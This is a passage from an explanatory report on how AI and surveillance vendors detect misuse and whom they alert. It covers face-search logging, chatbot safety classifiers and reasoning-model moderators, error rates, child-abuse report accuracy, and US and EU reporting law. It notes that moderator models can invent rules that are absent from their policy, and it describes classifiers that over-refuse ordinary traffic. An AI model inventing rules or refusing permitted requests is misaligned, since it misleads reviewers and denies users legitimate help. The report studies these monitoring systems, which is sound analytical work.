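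Finally, a reviewer at the company examines each flag within two working days and, unless there is a plainly innocent explanation, sends an alert to the city's independent police monitor. The contract names the monitor, who has agreed in advance to receive alerts. The alert includes the case number, the number of searches and the source of the footage, but leaves out faces and names because sending them would spread the identities the norm is meant to protect.

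Suppose someone smashes a shop window with a hammer at a march of 4,000 people. A detective searches for that person's face, and the search isn't flagged. Two days later, another officer enters the same case number and searches for 60 faces from the front of the march. Every search passes the first check because the case is real, but the eleventh face triggers the flag. The reviewer sees 60 searches for one broken window, which looks bad, but the officer may be trying to find witnesses. The vendor can't determine whether that is true, but the monitor might be able to by asking for the case file.

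| Requirement | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Case number for every search | The number exists, the case is open and the log entry is complete | Whether the case is a genuine reason for this search |
| Flag on bulk searches of crowd footage | How many different faces came from footage with the same recorded place and day | Whether the footage shows a protest, whether the protest was lawful, and whether the police had grounds to identify so many people |
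| Alert to the police monitor | It went out on time, to the right address, without faces or names | Whether the flag deserves an alert, and what to do about it |

The right-hand column contains nearly everything the norm is about. A company could train a classifier to estimate some of it, but Aizenberg and van den Hoven suggest looking at what a task involves beyond its measurable goal before giving it to a machine. Part of the point of reviewing a search is that an officer has to explain it to a person who might disagree, and that would no longer happen if a classifier did the review, even if it reached all the same verdicts.

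Consultation would probably change these requirements. Protest organisers might point out that a vigil of eight people could never trigger the flag. If the company lowered the threshold to three, detectives would complain about flags after every football riot. The police union might object that the log records its members' work in great detail, and the Council of Europe lists excessive surveillance of a system's operators as a risk. The company could partly address that objection by logging only searches and barring the use of the log for performance reviews. The people with the most to fear from the police, such as migrants without papers, may not take part in the consultation.

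The company should also ask why the product allows bulk searches at all. If it accepted at most ten faces from any one event, mass identification would be much harder and the company would have fewer flags to review. But the police would lose a tool they might badly want after a terrorist attack on a crowd. One compromise would be to require a judge's order for searches above the limit.

Consultation can also end in a decision not to build the product. For Aizenberg and van den Hoven, if no design supports the norms well enough, the hierarchy shows which rights would suffer, and the responsible choice is not to use AI. Cronin and colleagues, who wrote for a network of 15 civil liberties groups, want a ban on police face recognition in general because they think no legislation can currently make it safe. If the company invites such groups only after signing its first contract, it has already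 rejected their main recommendation.

### What the requirements cost

None of the three requirements is technically very hard, but their costs differ. The case number check has to connect to each force's records system, and those systems vary, so the company has to repeat some of the engineering for every customer. The bulk flag needs tuning and reviewers, and the number of reviewers depends mainly on how often the flag is wrong. The alert is the cheapest to program but probably the hardest to sell, because a police chief would be buying a product that reports on the police. The police may want the log, though, because it helps prosecutors show how officers identified a suspect.

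The final US guidance on surveillance exports suggests delivering the product through the cloud instead of installing it on the customer's premises, and using licence keys that expire unless renewed, according to Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020). Cloud access makes flags and alerts much easier to run, but it requires the police to send their searches to a company's servers, which some forces won't accept.

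Invented figures show how a manager might weigh this. Suppose the three features cost $600,000 to build and $400,000 a year to run, and each police customer brings in $50,000 of gross profit a year. Over three years, the features cost $1.8 million and each customer brings in $150,000, so the features pay for themselves if they win or keep 12 more customers than they lose. If they also remove a 5% chance of a $6 million lawsuit, they save an expected $300,000, and the break-even number falls to 10.

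### What could pay for them

The protesters who benefit from these features don't buy the product, so a vendor will tend to build too few of the features unless someone else gives it an incentive to build more.

Liability is one possible source of pressure. *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Cohn and Galperin, 2019) lists lawsuits EFF took part in against Cisco, over surveillance of the Falun Gong religious minority and Cisco's work on China's internet controls, and against IBM, over surveillance in apartheid-era South Africa. Such suits are expensive even for a company that wins. But a federal appeals court ruled against the South African plaintiffs in 2015, so the threat may be weaker than the list suggests.

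B-Tech's *Taking Action to Address Human Rights Risks Related to End-Use* and Shift (2021), a non-profit that specialises in the UN Guiding Principles, both point out that under the Principles a vendor can sometimes contribute to a harm that someone else does with its product. A vendor that keeps selling to a police force after its product has flagged that force a dozen times can hardly plead ignorance, so a cautious lawyer might advise against building the flagging feature. A rule that held vendors responsible for what they could reasonably have detected would remove much of the advantage of leaving it out.

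Procurement rules look more promising for this product. If the city writes all three requirements into its tender, every bidder must bear the cost, so the alert no longer puts an honest vendor at a disadvantage. City councils also answer more directly than police departments do to the people who march.

Access to markets is a similar incentive. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires systems that identify people remotely by their biometrics to log each use, including the database searched and the people who verified the result. A vendor that wants European customers therefore already has a reason to build something close to the first requirement. But the logging duty doesn't give vendors a reason to build an alert to a police monitor.

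A company's reputation matters most when it influences investors or large customers. The Surveillance Technologies Accountability Project's *Navigating the surveillance technology system* (2022) gives investors questions to ask surveillance technology companies, including whether people harmed by a product can get a remedy. It sorts the companies by level of risk but leaves the decision to the investor. *State Department signals increased focus* (2019), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also told companies in AI and face recognition to consider how others could misuse their products, as well as the intended uses.

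### The industry objection and EFF's reply

In 2019, the U.S. Department of State published its draft list of design features for comment, including alerts to the exporter. Three trade associations, representing exporters, chipmakers and technology companies, argued in a joint response that some of the features could cost more than a company would earn from the product (NFTC, SIA and ITI, 2019). They also argued that customers would be reluctant to buy from a manufacturer that could limit what they did after the sale, and that foreign rivals would encourage those customers to "design out" American technology. The associations gave no figures to support these claims.

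The associations' security argument is stronger. Attackers could take over a kill switch, and a government could use one to cut off its citizens' communications. Withholding software updates from an abusive customer may leave everyone on its network exposed. They also doubted that a supplier should disable a product after every credible complaint, since the complaint might be minor and the product might carry data for many innocent people.

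The department dropped the kill switch in response to feedback. One of its officials told an advisory committee that there had been "a strong opinion" on it, "so we outright deleted that", according to Communications Daily's *Commerce Delays on Tech Controls Frustrate Industry* (2019).

How far the objection applies depends on the product. A chipmaker that sells through distributors knows little about which cameras its chips end up in, and an alert to the exporter would be nearly impossible. The face-search company knows its customer, signs a contract with it and configures the software for it. NFTC, SIA and ITI themselves wrote that customised products can carry higher risks but also offer more opportunities for safeguards.

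ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the department's aim but feared for US jobs and technological leadership. It pointed out that many companies can't judge whether a foreign agency is likely to violate human rights. It wanted the government to give them more help, example scenarios of products and countries to avoid, and a process for establishing that an export is reasonable, though that process would end with the sale. The scenarios would help a design team, because a concrete case is much easier to turn into a requirement than a general warning.

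When there are credible concerns about abuse, EFF's Cohn and Galperin want companies to design systems that resist it and let people identify it. They say a company that can't do this should turn down the sale or end its support for the product. They also want companies to audit themselves and report publicly.

EFF and the trade associations both wanted the guidance to stay voluntary. EFF's reasons included protecting independent security researchers, who need some of the same tools that abusers use. When a safeguard proves impractical, the trade associations would let the company sell without it, but EFF would have the company forgo the sale.

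Suppose the police in the invented city accept the log and the flag but refuse any alert to the monitor. By the associations' reasoning, the company should sell the product with the other two features. By EFF's, it should probably refuse the sale. There is a good case for refusing, because the alert is the only one of the three requirements that informs anyone outside the police and the vendor of a suspicious search. But a rival may then supply the city with software that has no log either. EFF hoped the guidance would become standard for companies around the world, and it urged the State Department to check how many were following it.

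## How does an AI product recognise a prohibited use, and how often is it wrong?

The invented face-search company could look for misuse by counting searches, because officers had to enter a case number and the source of each image. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot has less information to work with, because its users can type whatever they like. A crime novelist may ask some of the same questions as a person planning a murder. Large vendors therefore combine several methods, from automatic checks that need little computing power and run on every conversation to human reviewers who read a small share of them.

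OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company combines automated tools with human review to look for violence and other harm in ChatGPT. The tools include hash matching, classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists. Trained staff then assess what the tools flag, and OpenAI notifies the police in the most serious cases.

### Matching known files

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file and can use to identify it, like a fingerprint. When investigators find a photograph of child abuse, an organisation such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of this material in the US, can add the photograph's hash to a list that it shares with companies. When a user uploads an image, a company's software calculates the image's hash and checks whether it is on the list. The company never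 needs a copy of the original photograph.

A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters the file, even by resizing a picture. Companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look similar. The software counts the digits that differ between two hashes and treats the pictures as a match if the count is within a set limit. Raising the limit finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

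Anthropic compares images that people upload to its products with databases of known abuse material, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). For this kind of matching, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to Meta's PDQ for images and YouTube's CSAI Match for videos.

False matches seem to be very rare. Hany Farid, who helped Microsoft develop the perceptual hash PhotoDNA, has put its false-match rate at about one in 50 billion. But the method only finds files on an existing list, so it can't recognise a new photograph or a plan described in words. A match doesn't show why a person has the file. Someone with a terrorist group's video might be a supporter or a journalist writing about the group.

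### Classifiers and reasoning models

Vendors use classifiers to detect material that nobody has catalogued. To build a traditional classifier, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the model learns from the labels. The model never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). If most of the threats in the training data mention guns, the classifier may flag harmless mentions of guns and miss threats that don't mention them.

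The output is usually a score, and the vendor sets the threshold at which the system flags a use. Lowering this threshold increases recall, the share of prohibited uses that the system catches, but also increases false positives. A low threshold can work if flagged material only goes to a second check, but a vendor that suspends accounts automatically needs a much higher one.

Image classifiers work in much the same way. Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, offers one that looks for abuse images that are not on the hash lists. Google's Content Safety API scores images so that reviewers know which to examine first.

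A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, can apply the policy directly. The vendor supplies the policy and the content, and the model returns a verdict with an explanation. OpenAI uses one internally, called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. In October 2025 the company released two similar open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run.

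The main advantage is flexibility. If a vendor decides that its ban on planning violence shouldn't cover historical battles, staff can edit the policy text instead of labelling new examples and retraining a classifier. OpenAI often starts a new product with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks, so early users probably get more false positives than later ones.

Reasoning models are also slow and expensive. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing power. To save money, the company first runs a small classifier that flags anything on topics such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner examines only the flagged material. Safety Reasoner therefore can't catch prohibited uses that the classifier misses. If each stage catches 95% of the prohibited uses that reach it, the two together catch about 90%.

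The newer method isn't always more accurate. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), its report on tests of the two open-weight models, OpenAI also warns that a model's reasoning can include invented content, such as rules that aren't in the policy it received. A reviewer who copied that reasoning into an alert could accuse someone of breaking an invented rule.

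Anthropic's system combines elements of both methods. Its classifiers are Claude models that Anthropic has either instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations, and the system can run several at once on the same conversation.

### Patterns across conversations and accounts

A single message often looks harmless without its context. A user might ask when an office building opens, for example, and the question would be worrying only because he had talked the week before about a manager who fired him. OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's recognition of such warning signs in long conversations, and its reviewers consider a user's behaviour over time. The company also looks for other accounts belonging to people it has banned.

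The same history can also show that a user did nothing prohibited. If someone has spent a month drafting chapters of a thriller, a reviewer who reads only the scene with the bomb will probably mistake it for a prohibited use. This is a reason to let reviewers see more of the history, even though doing so conflicts with data minimisation.

OpenAI has published less about how it detects patterns than about its classifiers. Pattern detection is also harder to test, because a realistic test needs weeks of a person's messages and reliable knowledge of what that person intended.

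### What OpenAI's reviewers do

Once the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context. OpenAI limits what reviewers can access and requires them to work in secure systems. Some cases also start with a complaint from another user or an outsider, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. For child abuse material, OpenAI says its experts review content only when a classifier flags potential abuse. This protects most users' privacy, but the experts won't find what the classifiers miss.

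The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find a violation or ask for a more detailed review. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and it may close the person's other accounts. Most cases end at this stage.

When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates it in more depth and rates the risk using structured criteria. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. The test is deliberately flexible, because a person planning violence may never tell ChatGPT the target, the method and the date. If OpenAI required all three, fewer innocent people would be reported, but it would miss more attackers.

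If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's and reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may also notify the parent without sharing the conversation.

OpenAI reverses bans and other enforcement decisions when users appeal successfully. Accuracy matters much more when reviewers decide whether to refer a user to the police, because an appeal can't undo a police visit. In its April account, OpenAI doesn't say how many flags its reviewers dismiss or how often the reviewers are wrong.

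### What the published error rates measure

Companies measure errors. Microsoft, for instance, says it tracks precision, recall and over-blocking for the classifiers in its search engine Bing. But most of the detailed public figures come from tests on prepared examples. The table shows some of OpenAI's results from October 2025.

| Model | Correct under every policy at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
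|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Safety Reasoner's score of 52.2% comes from a strict test, in which OpenAI gave each model several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if every label matched the experts' labels. With ten policies, a model that was right 94% of the time on each would get all ten right only about 54% of the time, if its errors were independent. So the score doesn't mean that half of Safety Reasoner's flags are wrong, but it does suggest that a vendor shouldn't rely on such a model alone to decide which rules a user has broken.

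F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A score of 80% could mean that both are 80%, or that precision is 70% and recall 93%. F1 hides this difference, which matters to the people reported because 20% of flags are wrong in the first case and 30% in the second. ToxicChat consists of real questions that people asked an open-source chatbot, so it is closer to ordinary use than many tests, but it covers toxic language more than criminal plans.

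Anthropic has measured a system on real traffic, though that system only blocks answers and doesn't report anyone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, describes classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. These raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. A successor, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), had a refusal rate of 0.05%. Since hardly anyone asks for help with such weapons, nearly all of those refusals were probably false positives. The improvement is large, but the topic is unusually narrow, and a classifier for "planning violence" could mistake far more innocent conversations for prohibited ones.

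Successful appeals are another measure, but a poor one. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. In the second half it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals. Many of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead of appealing, while some people with a good case may not have bothered to appeal. Anthropic also judges the appeals itself.

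### Why intent and context are hard to read

A user who asks how long the police usually take to reach a particular school might be a parent, a teacher on the safety committee, a local reporter or someone planning an attack. A better model would detect more clues in the conversation, but sometimes the conversation doesn't contain the fact that would distinguish these users. In those cases, neither a better model nor a human reviewer reading the same words can tell them apart.

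People also say violent things that they don't mean. Someone who writes "I'm going to kill my brother" after an argument is usually just angry. OpenAI wants people to be able to discuss violence in fiction, history and politics, and to express fear or anger, so it can't treat every mention of violence as a violation. Fiction is especially difficult because OpenAI also bans people who ask for stories that sexualise children, so a classifier can't exempt all stories. It still has to take the fictional setting into account, or it would flag ordinary crime novels.

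The meaning of a request can also depend on the product. A question about lethal doses is routine in a tool for hospital pharmacists and more worrying in a homework app. The vendor may know little about how its customer has deployed the model, especially if the customer built the app and the vendor supplies only the model.

Language adds another source of error. On a translated test of general knowledge, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 85.3% in Spanish but 60.2% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI notes that this test doesn't directly measure how well the model classifies content. Still, a model that understands a language less well is likely to misread jokes and insults in it more often, so speakers of that language would face more false flags, less protection, or both.

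Developers score a classifier against labels from human experts, but experts disagree about borderline cases, so the correct label is sometimes uncertain. A classifier that matches the labels perfectly will still repeat any mistakes the experts share.

### Rare crimes and the base rate

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false flags if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the base rate $b$, the recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$, which is the share of permitted uses that the system wrongly flags:

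$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

The top of the fraction counts the correct flags, and the bottom adds the false ones. When $b$ is tiny, nearly everyone is in the group where any flag is false, so even with a small $f$, false flags can far outnumber correct ones.

A classifier that scores well on a benchmark can still be wrong in most of its flags when the prohibited use is rare. Roughly 7% of the prompts in the ToxicChat benchmark are toxic. A classifier with 80% precision and 80% recall on that set has a false positive rate of about 1.5%. If a vendor used it, with the same recall and false positive rate, to detect something that one user in a million does, only about one flag in 19,000 would be correct.

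A worked example shows what a much better system might achieve. It uses a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, the number OpenAI gave in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and all the rates are assumptions. One user in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. The classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. A reviewer then reads each flag and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. A second reviewer checks the remaining flags with the same accuracy.

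| Stage | Planners still flagged | Other people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 1,188 | about 1.2 million | 0.1% |
| After one review | 1,069 | 12,000 | 8% |
| After two reviews | 962 | 120 | 89% |

The final precision of 89% is high for a crime this rare. It depends almost entirely on the reviewers, who remove all but 120 of the 1.2 million false flags. But the reviewers also wrongly dismiss 226 of the 238 planners whom the system fails to identify. The classifier misses the other 12.

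The first review would also need some 2,500 people working full time, because 1.2 million flags a week at five minutes each take about 100,000 hours. The second review would need only 27 people at that speed, so the vendor could give each case much more time. Each first-stage reviewer would read 480 flags a week and come across a real planner about once a fortnight. Staying alert for that case is difficult, and Therac-25 operators learned to dismiss error messages under much less monotonous conditions.

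Real systems would do worse, because the example treats the errors at each stage as independent. In practice, a conversation that misleads the classifier may also mislead the reviewers. For example, the classifier and both reviewers might mistake a novelist's convincing murder plot for a real plan. Suppose the second reviewer, working from the same conversations and policy as the first, dismisses only half of the 12,000 remaining false flags instead of 99%. Then 6,000 innocent people remain flagged along with the 962 planners, and precision falls from 89% to 14%.

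A vendor can reduce this problem by giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as a longer account history, or by using a reviewer with different expertise, such as a psychologist. Either helps more than asking another person to reread the same evidence. OpenAI's deeper investigations seem designed to do this, since they add context and expertise, but outsiders can't tell how much they help without error rates.

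Precision also depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If only one user in ten million were planning violence, the original system, with independent errors, would end up flagging 96 planners and 120 innocent people, a precision of 44%. Nobody knows the true rate, which also depends on where the vendor draws the line between planning and fantasising.

Even the classifier's 0.1% is demanding, because it applies to each person over a whole week. With a lower false positive rate of 0.05% per exchange with the chatbot, someone who has 100 exchanges in a week has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Vendors that publish an error rate should say whether they are counting messages, conversations or people.

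### How many reports of child abuse images prove useful?

The field evidence is best for suspected child abuse images, because companies have reported them for many years. AI vendors now file these reports too, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 (52%) concerned something criminally relevant under German law, according to the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). In June 2026, the BKA was getting more than 500 reports a day from the US, and about half were still irrelevant to criminal law (Meister, 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, netzpolitik.org).

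Meister calls the other half false reports. That is a fair description for the people in them, but it doesn't mean that half of the companies' matches were wrong. The companies report under US law and their own rules, and some of what they report may be legal in Germany. A hash match can therefore be technically correct and still lead to a report that the German police can't use. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, objected that the false reports intrude on the intimate lives of minors, whom the system should protect.

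Few cases reach local investigators. The BKA forwarded cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. One case can include several reports, so the other 190,000 weren't necessarily worthless. But BKA staff had to look through them, and heise online describes the office as already overwhelmed.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained Irish police data on 4,192 NCMEC referrals from 2020. The police confirmed abuse material in 852 (20%) and classed 471 (11%) as false positives, including pictures of children playing on a beach. Many of the other referrals were hard to act on for other reasons. The police also kept data on people they had cleared, so someone wrongly reported could remain in police records long after the investigation ended.

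Investigators in the US have complained about Meta in particular. One described many of its tips as "just kind of junk", according to Briefly's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say*. Some tips described nothing criminal, while others suggested a crime but lacked the images or text police would need to pursue it. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta replied that it reports more than its peers because it invests more in detection, and that it has built tools to maintain the quality of its reports. Meta and the investigators could both be right, because a company that lowers its threshold for reporting will find more abuse but also send more useless tips.

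Precision is still far higher for child abuse images than in the example of planned violence, where one flag in a thousand was correct before human review. This is partly because NCMEC handles the reports before the police receive them. More importantly, possessing the file is usually the crime itself, whereas a conversation about violence is at most a sign of a crime that may never happen. A vendor that relies on the German figures to predict that half its violence referrals will be right is probably being optimistic.

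The figures also leave out abuse that companies failed to detect and include little information about convictions. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning of private messages, emphasises these gaps in *Chat control evaluation report*. He quotes the European Commission's 2025 evaluation as finding that the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate.

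Police can make the same mistakes as companies. In June 2026, the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse material. The material was actually two legal YouTube videos, at least one apparently a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, concluded that the police had obviously not checked the videos. The BKA admitted the error only after he asked.

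The best-known false reports about individuals came from Google. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reported on two fathers, in San Francisco and Houston, who had photographed their young sons' infected genitals because medical staff had asked for pictures. The fathers' phones automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers. The images were new, so they could not have been on a hash list, but Google also used a classifier to detect unknown material. The company closed both accounts and reported the men, and the police investigated them.

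Human review didn't prevent this. Google said its reviewers had learned from paediatricians how to recognise medical conditions, but had seen no rash or redness in the San Francisco father's photographs. The reviewers, like the classifier, did not have the nurse's message asking for the photographs. San Francisco police searched the father's account under a warrant, learned the reason for the photographs and concluded that no crime had occurred. Police in Houston cleared the other father too. Google still refused to restore either account, and the San Francisco father lost his email, phone number and years of family photographs.

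## Who gets the alert, and what does the law require?

Every possible recipient of an alert has a drawback. For example, if Google had asked the San Francisco father about his photographs before reporting him, it would also have had to ask real abusers, who would have deleted the evidence.

### Seven possible recipients

| Recipient | What it can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Explain an innocent use, stop, or call a crisis line | A guilty user destroys evidence or switches to another product |
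| The customer's administrator, such as a school's IT manager | Check the context and suspend one user without cutting off the rest | The administrator ordered the misuse, or punishes someone over a private matter |
| The vendor | Review the flag, block the use, close the account | It sees only its own product and may not want to lose a large customer |
| A parent or trusted contact | Talk to the person, stay with them, remove a weapon | The contact is the person they fear, or learns a secret that puts them at risk |
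| A clearing house, such as NCMEC for child abuse reports in the US | Combine duplicate reports, rank them by urgency, find the right police force | Poor reports pile up and delay the urgent ones |
| A regulator | Investigate a company or public body, impose fines, compare vendors | It works slowly, has little power over individuals, and may support the abuse |
| The police | Search a home, seize weapons, make an arrest | Officers confront an innocent person, keep a record of them, or persecute a dissident |

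The best recipient for an alert depends mainly on who is misusing the product. A school administrator is well placed to ask a pupil about a disturbing essay. When the customer is the one misusing it, as with a police force that searches for protesters' faces, an alert to the customer's own administrator achieves very little.

A vendor can send alerts to more than one kind of recipient. OpenAI already alerted the police and some parents when, in April 2026, it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact who may be notified if the user needs support. Because users choose the contact in advance, the feature avoids much of the privacy objection. It will probably do more to prevent suicide than attacks on others, because someone planning an attack has little reason to sign up.

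A clearing house depends on the quality of the reports companies send. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that reports identify the account, include the relevant prompts and files, give the likely country and the times, and mark any imminent danger. Companies should also combine everything about one user into a single report instead of filing one for each image. When these details are missing, investigators have to find them before they can judge how urgent a case is.

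OpenAI also wants US states to protect companies from liability when they detect and report child exploitation in good faith, but not when they are negligent. That would remove a reason to hesitate before reporting a real case. But combined with fines for missed reports, it would strengthen the incentive to over-report that Takáts described in banking.

### The US duty to report without a duty to search

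US law requires online providers to report apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible after they gain "actual knowledge" of it. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and enticement, and increased the time companies must preserve reported content from 90 days to a year, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*. Providers may also report abuse that is only planned or imminent, but they don't have to.

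Under the U.S. Code, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. But the same section doesn't require anyone to monitor users or look for the material, so a company that never scans its users' files breaks no federal reporting rule and will rarely have anything to report.

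Federal law imposes no comparable duty to report a user who seems to be planning a murder. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits communications and storage services from giving the contents of users' messages to the government. However, a provider may disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

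The emergency exception leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI's threshold of imminent and credible risk fits fairly well within it. A user who describes an attack planned for next summer is a harder case, because there may not be an emergency yet. The company might then rely on another exception, such as the user's consent through the terms of service. It is also not fully settled whether the Act covers chatbot conversations.

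### When a company becomes an agent of the state

Congress has a constitutional reason for not ordering companies to search. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant. The amendment doesn't restrict a private company unless the company acts as an "instrument or agent" of the government. In that case, a court may exclude the evidence the company found.

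The leading case, *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), concerned drug and alcohol tests on railway workers. Federal rules authorised some of the tests without requiring them, but the rules also overrode conflicting agreements, gave the regulator a right to some results and penalised workers who refused. The Supreme Court held that the government had encouraged the tests so strongly that the Fourth Amendment applied. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) warns that giving online companies incentives to search could also make the Fourth Amendment apply, even without an explicit order.

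Courts have so far treated voluntary scanning as a private search. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Andreas W. Rauch Sharak*, Google flagged four files in a man's photo account, an employee looked at them, and a detective then viewed them without a warrant. The judges upheld the man's conviction in February 2026, unanimously according to The Law Reporters' *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2026). They found that no police officer took part in Google's search and that Google had its own business reasons for keeping abuse material off its service. They also relied on the statute's clause that providers need not search, which is written as a privacy protection but also helps prosecutors.

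A federal appeals court in Denver held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent, in an opinion Neil Gorsuch wrote before he joined the Supreme Court. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, later agreed that NCMEC is governmental. According to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, the Second Circuit still allowed the evidence, which came from scanning by the messaging company Kik.

Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has matched to a known image but no company employee has viewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that an investigator had violated the Fourth Amendment by viewing such email attachments without a warrant. The Second Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Maher*, though it thought the match might well justify a warrant. Three other federal appeals courts have let police view such files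 without one. In January 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court joined them in Michael Gasper's case, which involved a 16-second video that Snapchat's software had flagged. It reasoned that the police were virtually certain to find nothing significant beyond what the match had already revealed.

Gasper petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court for review that April (*Michael Joseph Gasper v. Wisconsin*, docket, 2026). In a supporting brief, the Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026) argues that a company's reporting is "coerced by government mandate", which would make it harder to call the whole process private.

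For AI vendors, these cases make human review legally useful as well as fairer to users. A classifier's rating of a conversation as threatening is much less certain than a file match, so police would have a weak argument for reading the conversation without a warrant if no employee had read it. If a reviewer has read it, police can probably read the same passages without a warrant, but they would normally need one for the rest of the account.

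A law that extended mandatory reporting to other crimes would test the doctrine further. Park (2025) examines the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would require online providers to report certain drug crimes. The bill copies the child abuse statute but also prohibits deliberate blindness to violations, which would push companies towards large automated searches. Identifying drug crimes also requires much more context than identifying abuse images. Identifying violent plans requires at least as much, so a similar law for chatbots would have the same weakness.

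The constitutional problem makes a scanning mandate risky but doesn't rule it out. Courts allow some searches without a warrant in emergencies. And even if a court excludes the evidence and the prosecution fails, the arrest may already have prevented a shooting.

### The EU's rules on threats to life and on AI systems

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further than US law. Since February 2024, it has required hosting services to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when they become aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. If a hosting service can't tell which member state is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

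The trigger is a "suspicion", and the danger need not be imminent. A company that applied OpenAI's threshold everywhere could therefore report too little in Europe. But the Act prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so Article 18 applies only to what a company has noticed.

It is less clear how far the article applies to chatbots. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. Saved conversations and uploaded files seem to fit that description, but answers generated by the model fit it less well. Anthropic publishes a transparency report under the Act, which suggests it considers at least part of its service covered.

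The EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and, with exceptions, inferring emotions at work or school. The ban covers use as well as sale, so an employer that uses a general video tool to detect workers' emotions breaks the law unless an exception applies. The Act doesn't require the tool's vendor to report that employer.

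The Act creates reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help police identify people. The customer, which the Act calls the deployer, must monitor the system and inform the vendor and the authorities of a serious incident. The vendor must then report it to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for such systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products like machinery.

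A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm, major disruption of infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights law. The typical case is a medical system that misses tumours. Deliberate misuse might qualify if it caused such a result, but the duty to report would arise after the harm. Since August 2025, the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

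The deployer rules do not cover a private individual who uses a chatbot to plan an attack, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer. In the EU, Article 18 is the main provision that covers such a person.

### California's incident and chatbot laws

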